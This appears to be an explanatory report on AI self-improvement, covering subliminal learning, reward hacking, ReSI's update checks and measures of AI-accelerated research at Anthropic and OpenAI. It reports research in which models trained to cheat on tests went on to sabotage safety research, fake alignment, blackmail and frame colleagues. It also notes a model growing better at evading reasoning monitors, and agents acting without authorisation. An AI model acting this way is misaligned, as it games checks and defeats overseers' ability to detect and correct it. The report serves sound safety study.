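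One proposed explanation is that a network uses the same weights for many tokens, so making one token more likely can also make unrelated ones more likely. Suppose an instruction to love owls makes the teacher write 412 slightly more often. Training the student to write 412 may then make "owl" more likely too, if the student's weights link the two in the same way as the teacher's.

That would explain why a shared starting model matters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the transfer is most consistent between models with the same starting model, but can also occur between different models if the questions cover many subjects. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of teacher and student. This strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama,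 which suggests that it depends more on accidental features of the weights than on meaning. When a model trains on its own output, teacher and student always share a starting model.

### How fragile the transfer is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious doubts. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Its *rank* sets how much the addition can change. Before any training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50 per cent at rank 32 and 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

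It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 8, the share of answers that named the wolf was:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for traits to spread. But the last row still gives some cause for concern, because a tester who used only Qwen's usual prompt would have seen almost no mention of wolves from a model that named them nearly every time under another prompt. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these results cannot settle whether the original experiments depended on LoRA.

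A tester may also look for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75 per cent of their comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. With 29 other traits in each comparison, one would often come out ahead by chance, so it is better evidence that related traits gained more than unrelated ones, on average, in all 30 experimental conditions. Every student and teacher started from the same model, and Zhao and Zhong leave commercial models and transfer between different models to later work.

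### Cheating that leads to other misconduct

Rewarding a model for cheating can also teach it other bad behaviour. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that results from training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code without telling the user. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can cause it. They trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks with loopholes, and the models that learned to exploit the loopholes also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

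In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the effect with a Llama model. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail. The system prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any tests ran. Models that learned to cheat were doing so almost all the time by the end.

The researchers then put the models in situations unrelated to passing tests. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In another, it could expand its role at a trading firm by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more overall, while models trained on the same problems without the loopholes showed no increase.

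Developers can remedy this by closing the loopholes, but only those they have found. MacDiarmid and colleagues had the most success with *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable. One prompt that Jose and Stastny used included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still cheated, but they scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that such a prompt moves a model towards the behaviour that training rewards, so training has less to change.

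This remedy is not yet reliable. A team at the UK AI Security Institute ran a similar experiment and found no measurable benefit from the remedy. *Inoculation Prompting* itself reports that the unwanted trait occasionally appeared in normal use. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour instead of removing it, so that it still appears in particular contexts.

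The spread is also uneven. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an o3-mini model that learned to tamper with tests about 80 per cent of the time. It sabotaged oversight more often than the model without this training, but both scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the change.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The training seemed to work, because the model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the unprotected models, with runs scoring from 0.37 to 0.55 on the combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprotected models.

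A similar set of documents did work when it linked reward hacking with a style of moral reasoning not previously connected to it. The researchers suspect that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They tested only one base model, and a larger set of documents might have worked where the first one failed. The result means that a model can give all the right answers between two rounds of development and still change in the wrong direction during the next.

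### The check in ReSI

ReSI, the system that repeatedly attacks a model and retrains it to be safer, is an attempt to stop faults from passing into the next round. Zheng and colleagues accept an update only if it meets three conditions:

- Attacks succeed less often than against the current model, usually on 128 test requests.
- The model fully answers 50 harmless requests almost as often as the original model did, with a loss of at most 3 percentage points.
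- It follows instructions almost as well as the original on 50 prompts, with the same limit.

ReSI compares each version with the original, which is a sensible precaution. If it compared each version with the previous one, a loss of 3 points a round could add up to 9 points in three rounds.

The check did reject harmful updates. In one round with Qwen, a promising candidate scored 6 points below the original on instruction following. ReSI rejected it but continued training it with reinforcement learning. The version that passed scored only 2 points below the original, and one difficult kind of attack succeeded against it 4 per cent of the time instead of 26.

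ReSI accepted between one and three updates per model. These are the scores before and after:

| Model | Ordinary attacks that succeed | X-Teaming attacks that succeed | Harmless requests answered | Hard science questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11.1% → 0.5% | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% | 83.8% → 86.9% |
| Ministral | 85.2% → 2.6% | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 71.2% → 66.2% |
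| DeepSeek | 35.2% → 0.7% | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 87.4% → 88.4% |
| Safin | 2.1% → 0.4% | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 72.2% → 73.7% |

Ministral lost 5 points on the science questions and 3 on a broader test of knowledge. The check could not have prevented these losses, because it tests neither reasoning nor knowledge. The loss on science is only 10 of 198 questions in a single run, so some of it may be chance.

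Small test sets can also miss real losses. Suppose the original model answers 48 of the 50 harmless requests, so a new version must answer at least 47. If the new version's true rate has dropped to 90 per cent, it will still pass about one time in four. ReSI tries several candidates, which makes it more likely that a flawed one will pass by chance.

The final results are not fully independent of the check. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the requests used to choose updates also appear in the final tests. GPT-4o judges safety in both the check and the final tests, so the same mistake could help an update pass and then raise its final score. GPT-4o grades each response from 1 to 5, and an attack counts as successful only if the response gets a 5, for complying fully with a harmful request. A response that contains explicitly forbidden material but doesn't fully meet the request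 gets a 4 and counts as a successful defence. The fall in successful X-Teaming attacks is stronger evidence because that method wasn't used to choose the updates either, though it depends on the same judge.

The three conditions don't test for the other faults in these experiments. A model could lose rare knowledge, inherit a preference or become more willing to sabotage oversight and still pass, unless the change also affected its answers to those few requests. More tests would help, but someone has to think of each one.

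### Differences from real training

Faults are easier to produce in these experiments than in practice. In a subliminal learning experiment, researchers instruct the teacher to be obsessed with one thing and train the student only on its output. Developers usually mix material from many sources, which probably weakens any one teacher's influence. Few real training tasks have tests that a model can pass only by cheating, and engineers can fix a loophole once they notice it.

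These faults are harder to notice outside the laboratory. The researchers knew which trait they had given the teacher or which tests they had broken, and they had a model without the fault for comparison. A developer who releases one new model after another may have neither advantage.

Filters remove only the faults they can detect. In subliminal learning, traits still passed on after a filter had removed everything except numbers. Hadley and Gultepe propose examining how the data would change a model's weights, and in their tests these changes partly matched the trait they had given the teacher. Their method might help an auditor who suspects a particular trait, but nobody has shown that it can find an unknown one in a commercial training set.

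People can also repair a model after finding a fault, but the repair may not last. Jose and Stastny describe work in which Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on material meant to improve their alignment. The benefit often disappeared after further training. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests after each round, including those for faults they have already fixed.

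## How much AI now contributes to building AI

AI companies now give AI a large part of the work in each development cycle, including some of the testing. They publish figures on how much code AI writes and how quickly it completes set tasks. Neither measures how fast the models are improving, which is the rate that matters for the feedback loop. The best public evidence on that rate is from November 2026. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR thought most of the speed-up came from AI, but it was unsure of both conclusions.

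### Who writes the code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. Engineers still had to approve the code. For comparison, EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 per cent of their code in 2025.

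According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, by October Pichai no longer found the percentage meaningful, because AI now influenced nearly every line. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google launched Argon, a new AI system, for its own engineers. They submitted 30 per cent more code changes and had to reverse about a third fewer. A four-week comparison can't show how much of this was due to AI or whether it will last.

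Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80 per cent figure conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining code includes some that other programs generated automatically.

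AI can write a high share of the code without taking over the work people used to do. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent is 1.6 times the 2024 total. If Claude wrote 90 per cent, the remainder is 0.8 times that total. In both cases, most of Claude's code added to what people were already producing.

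Some of this extra work is useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work, so it did not bring the next model four years closer. The company concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in October 2025 that even a 90 per cent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

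### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels:

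| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it | Nothing |

By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

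Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A model might overrate work that resembles its own, and a message announcing a result may not include how often somebody had to correct the model. The boundary between the two middle levels matters most to the share rated "leads". Nearly two thirds of the work falls just below that level, and directing a model closely differs from supervising it only by degree, so a small change in how the raters apply the definitions could change the share substantially.

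Claude's share of the work can also rise because it does extra tasks, as happened with code. Suppose a laboratory does its usual 100 research tasks, and Claude leads another 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done. If the index counts tasks equally, Claude now leads 26 per cent of the work, although people are doing as much as before.

About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, but they still depend heavily on people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a later Anthropic report, which found that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up, directing and supervising AI accounted for 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22 per cent the following spring. People see little of what the agents do in between. Anthropic's monitoring system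 flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review and passes about 50 of them to a person.

OpenAI makes a similar claim. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI adds that "people still set our research priorities". A person also had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

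### Speed on set tasks

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the original checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

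This is strong evidence that Claude has become much better at one kind of engineering, since the task and the measure stayed the same. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real training speed-up, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The result is also weak evidence of how much faster a whole project would go. If code of this kind took up a tenth of a project's time, making it 3 times as fast would speed up the project by 7 per cent, and making it 52 times as fast would do so by 11 per cent. The later model is far more capable, but it adds little to the project's speed because the 3-fold improvement had already saved most of the time that could be saved.

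Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 64 per cent.

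The researchers were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had picked moments when they had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, the models beat the researcher only about 20 per cent of the time. If one decision in five is bad and the rest are good, a model with these scores would beat the researcher on about 29 per cent of all decisions. The improvement between models is informative, but the test does not show that Claude has better judgment than the people it works with. Even so, a model that identifies some of their bad decisions could save them a good deal of time.

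### Tests from outside the companies

METR estimates how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*. Claude Opus 3, from March 2024, had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two years later. According to Anthropic, horizons have recently doubled roughly every four months, whereas earlier they doubled every seven.

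A model with a horizon of several hours can still be too unreliable to leave alone for that long. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the same S-shaped curve held for shorter tasks, the model would reach 95 per cent only on tasks of about two minutes. Reliability matters in research because one step builds on another. If ten steps each succeed 80 per cent of the time, all ten will succeed in only about one attempt in ten, unless somebody catches the mistakes.

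The latest horizons are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. METR's range for Opus 4.5 extended beyond 20 hours, which it attributed to limited data. For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks. A model that completes nearly everything in the test might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. These measurements are good evidence of fast progress up to early 2026, but they can't show whether progress has sped up since.

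Research also requires judgment about what is worth doing, which a time horizon measures poorly. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with $3,000 in model credits and six days. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the outcome depended on the model, and got a similar result.

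The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not recall the answers from training, as models did with parts of SWE-bench Verified. The judges knew the subject in detail, but because they had answered the questions themselves, they may have been hard to convince that another answer was good. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's account of Claude, which can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at choosing goals. It also helps explain why the company's automated alignment researchers did so well. They had a single number to raise, whereas an agent given an open-ended question has to work out what a good answer would be.

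Agents do much better when the answer already exists. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. The success rate rose from about 20 per cent to nearly the maximum in fifteen months.

Naam finds little sign of acceleration in OpenAI's figures either. He reads the company's chart of results on real research tasks as flat, while many other scores were rising. This is one sceptic's reading of one chart. The results could be flat because the tasks are hard to score, or because the models still lack some ability that all the tasks require. Still, the chart does show that a company's headline claims can conflict with its results on actual research.

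### More code without more finished software

Two large studies compare how much code developers produce with how much software they finish. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives their results for the period after companies introduced coding agents:

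| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Requests to merge code | +23% |
| Completed tasks and major features | No statistically significant change |
| Average time from request to merging | +49% |
| Comments per request | +35% |
| Employees who review code | +14% |

Developers did not finish more tasks, even though the tasks had not become larger or more complex. Most of the time saved in writing code seems to have gone into checking it. The share of proposed changes that reviewers sent back also nearly doubled. Most companies had AI tools for reviewing code, but agents wrote less than a quarter of the review comments.

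Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

These are averages over ordinary companies, and the Harvard data end before the strongest models of 2026 came into wide use. AI laboratories have better models, more computing power and staff who know how to use them. But Anthropic has the same problem and names human code review as a new bottleneck. Claude now also checks every proposed change there. In the company's test on old code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, leaving the rest for people to find.

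Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies about the speed of research. The rise is too large to fit a simple model in which researchers used to split their time evenly between coding and other work, and always needed the two in fixed proportion. In that model, even instant coding would only let them double the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. Either the extra code replaces some of the other work, or much of it is worth less than the code people wrote before. Kwa says these conclusions are his own and that colleagues at METR disagree.

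Economists often describe partial replacement of this kind with a formula:

research output = *C*<sup>*a*</sup> × *W*<sup>1 − *a*</sup>

Here *C* is the amount of code, *W* is the amount of other work, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much code contributes to output. If *C* rises eightfold and *W* stays the same, output rises 2.8-fold when *a* is 0.5 but only 1.5-fold when *a* is 0.2. The same increase in code can therefore lead to very different increases in research output, even if the quality of the code doesn't fall.

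### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the pace of progress. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half people full-time, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

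METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a company's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, its pace is 1.9 times what it was. That is METR's central estimate for Anthropic since October 2025, but the figure depends on which models and methods go into it:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
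| The same data with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, make a large difference to the evidence that progress is accelerating. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are also consistent with Anthropic making one big jump with Mythos and otherwise continuing at the old rate. A single jump need not happen again, but further fast gains after Mythos are harder to explain that way.

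METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate their later rise. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to popular tests than other companies' models, in which case the industry's figures would be misleading rather than Anthropic's.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, even though Anthropic has been spending much more on computing power. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and it thinks that other factors played a large part in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure is a judgment based on interviews, surveys and internal records, as METR had no comparison with Anthropic working without AI.

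Together, these estimates imply that AI multiplied the pace of progress by somewhat less than two. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 without the additional help from AI, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding in September 2026 that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. The full effect could be larger, because AI was already giving researchers some help in the earlier period.

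Anthropic was more guarded in public than in private. In a risk report published in August, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that the pace was 1.97 times the earlier pace. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

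Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. In informal polls in October, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual productivity gains can differ from the company's overall gain. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

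Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would be consistent with an overall figure of 2. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would go about twice as fast. The remaining 45 per cent could include waiting for experiments to finish, reviewing results and deciding what to try next.

METR's measure has weaknesses too. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

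Readers also have to take much of the assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In his full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but did not list them. He also mentioned METR's view that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, but did not say whether he shared it. He wrote that AI is speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

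In a runaway loop, each generation of models would raise the pace more than the last one did. A doubled pace is a large change, but one year of faster growth is too short a record to tell whether that is happening.

### Connecting code to progress

Laboratories could find out how code output, task time and progress on the next model are related by varying the AI that researchers use. A company could randomly assign research projects to use either its newest model or an older one, and give each project the same staff time and computing power. It would record how much code each project produced and how long its tasks took. Then it would measure what the project contributed to the next main model, such as how much it reduced the computing power needed to reach a given test score.

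Suppose the projects with the newer model produce three times as much code, finish their experiments twice as fast and contribute 20 per cent more to the next model. Only the last number belongs in a model of the feedback loop. If the company repeated the trial with each generation, it could also see whether that advantage was growing. Cunningham and colleagues propose a complementary trial that varies the amounts of labour and computing power.

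Such a trial would be expensive, and a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to withhold its best model from half of its projects. Researchers with the older model would also use some tools that colleagues had built with the newer one, which would make the difference look too small. The most valuable research ideas are rare, so a trial with a few dozen projects might miss the most important one.

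*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes metrics for companies and governments, suggests some records that would be easier to collect. One is how researchers spend their time. If AI writes most of the code but researchers spend the saved hours on review, a time log would show this but a count of merged lines would not. Another is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than people. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing researchers' labour or that experiments have become more expensive, so the record is most useful if it separates the cost of running AI assistants from the cost of experiments.

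Anthropic already holds much of this information. According to thezvi's summary of the assessment, METR had access to data on spending on AI agents over time, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, and which staff had contributed to progress. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace. Whether the report settles anything will depend on how much of this data Anthropic includes.

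## Expert opinion and proposed limits on self-improvement

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and was still unsure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anyone setting limits on self-improvement therefore has to rely partly on expert judgment. Researchers agree more about the danger of automating AI research than about whether it would lead to a runaway process.

### What 25 researchers said in interviews

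Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked at other firms or nonprofits. They found seven of the interviewees through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

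Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked first whether and how AI would automate AI research, then how companies would use such systems and how others should respond, and finally about risks and rules. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. But most of the questions were about any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models, a much broader group that might already include good coding assistants.

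| View | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is one of the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| It would make other AI risks worse | 18 |
| AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it | 17 |
| Technical limits cast doubt on explosive growth | 16 |
| Having good research ideas is a different skill from carrying them out | 15 |
| AI systems could not achieve recursive self-improvement | 2 |

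Many of these numbers are counts of people who brought a point up, so more might have agreed if the interviewers had asked everyone directly. Since 20 of the 25 saw a severe risk and 16 doubted explosive growth, at least 11 did both. These views are compatible, because a large but limited speed-up could also outpace regulators and safety researchers.

Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research by steadily improving current methods. Academics more often expected major obstacles. People in both groups thought companies might keep their best research systems to themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to do so, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. One reason for secrecy is that serving customers uses limited computing power that a company could use for research instead. One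 former company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' pay. A startup founder replied that companies have to raise billions of dollars every year and need products to show investors.

### Why some researchers doubt a runaway

Researchers who doubted explosive growth often cited the same bottlenecks that appear in the mathematical models. Computing power came up in eleven interviews and data in five. The sceptics also thought AI would need fundamental breakthroughs to keep improving without human oversight, and would otherwise get stuck on small improvements to existing methods.

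A PhD student argued that current language models could not produce ideas that change a whole field. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart in advance. The student added that a model tends to learn what is typical in its training data, and the valuable ideas are exceptions. Two others thought AI could easily produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was rejecting the bad ones.

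The computer scientist Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, points out that researchers can also stumble on a good idea by trying many things. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train a language model from scratch, and it did so after that single request. The result was poor, but when he asked for improvements, the system tried and tested many of them with some success. Trying many ideas can make up for weak judgment when each test takes little time and computing power, but it helps much less when each idea needs a month of training on thousands of chips.

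One doubter, a researcher at a leading company, objected to the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will suddenly start working, saying that "it seems much more gradual". A professor from China said that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies are more interested in making money from applications.

The interviews are now over a year old. Some participants said the systems of the time could do software tasks of one or two hours, and one thought reaching 40 hours would take perhaps five more doublings. By spring 2026, METR's lower bound for the best model was already 16 hours. Doubts about research ideas have held up better so far, since the agents that attempted two unpublished research projects in 2026 failed to satisfy the original authors.

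### How much weight to give insiders

People inside AI companies see evidence that nobody else does. One former company researcher said that over several years, he and his colleagues had seen confident objections turn out to be false. But people who already believe in fast progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have to impress investors. Academics have incentives too. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject with their peers risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

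The answers of the twenty researchers who named the same risk are also not independent of one another. Participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did, and ten of the 25 were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. Field sorted the themes alone, and Anthropic's Claude classified the answers behind several of the counts. The study is good evidence of the reasons well-informed people give, but it cannot show what share of all AI researchers agrees with them.

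Many people suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Conitzer doubts that any company would choose to advertise how much damage its product can do, and he thinks many of the employees who speak out are entirely sincere. He mentions Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation makes his sincerity more believable, but it does not make his forecast more accurate.

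Joint statements have a different weakness. People can sign the same words and mean different things by them. Field and colleagues cite a declaration from Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". One signatory might mean a model that trains its own successor without telling anyone. Another might also mean a coding agent that edits its own scaffold, which researchers already allow in experiments. A declaration can show that people want a limit, but someone still has to define what it covers.

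### The limits set by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as one of three areas of dangerous ability, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. In the April 2025 edition, a model reaches the High level if it improves on how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024 as much as assigning each of them a very good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI must then have strong security controls in place.

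A model reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that OpenAI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. At this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the High level for self-improvement. The company published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. OpenAI calls Astra the first model at this level that it has released outside the company, which leaves open whether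 it had used one internally before.

Besides the test on failed research experiments, OpenAI used four others:

- Write a small program that performs a calculation faster on an OpenAI chip and gives the same result.
- Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
- Improve an already trained model at one task within a fixed budget.
- Train a model on competition data and predict examples it has not seen.

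All of these tasks have a clear goal, so they provide little evidence of whether Astra can choose a good research problem. thezvi considers them too narrow for a full assessment without experience from daily use inside the company. He also points out that Astra and Sol have very similar scores on OpenAI's general capabilities index, although only Astra crossed the threshold.

OpenAI responded to the rating by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening containment during internal training and testing. Besides corrupted research, it is concerned that an agent might obtain passwords or model weights. As one safeguard, monitors read the reasoning a model writes down while it works. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading these monitors than GPT-6 Astra.

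Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of its pace of progress caused by AI. The company said in September 2026 that it had not reached this threshold. METR's later estimate is close to the threshold but too uncertain to say with confidence whether Anthropic is above or below it. thezvi also suggests that some of Anthropic's faster progress may be a one-time gain from catching up with OpenAI.

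Anthropic's yardstick and OpenAI's Critical level both measure the speed of research, not how strongly each gain contributes to the next. If a company's feedback strength passed 1 while its research was still progressing at a modest pace, the warning would come late.

### The training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its agents did things nobody had authorised, but neither pause was a response to runaway self-improvement.

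After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

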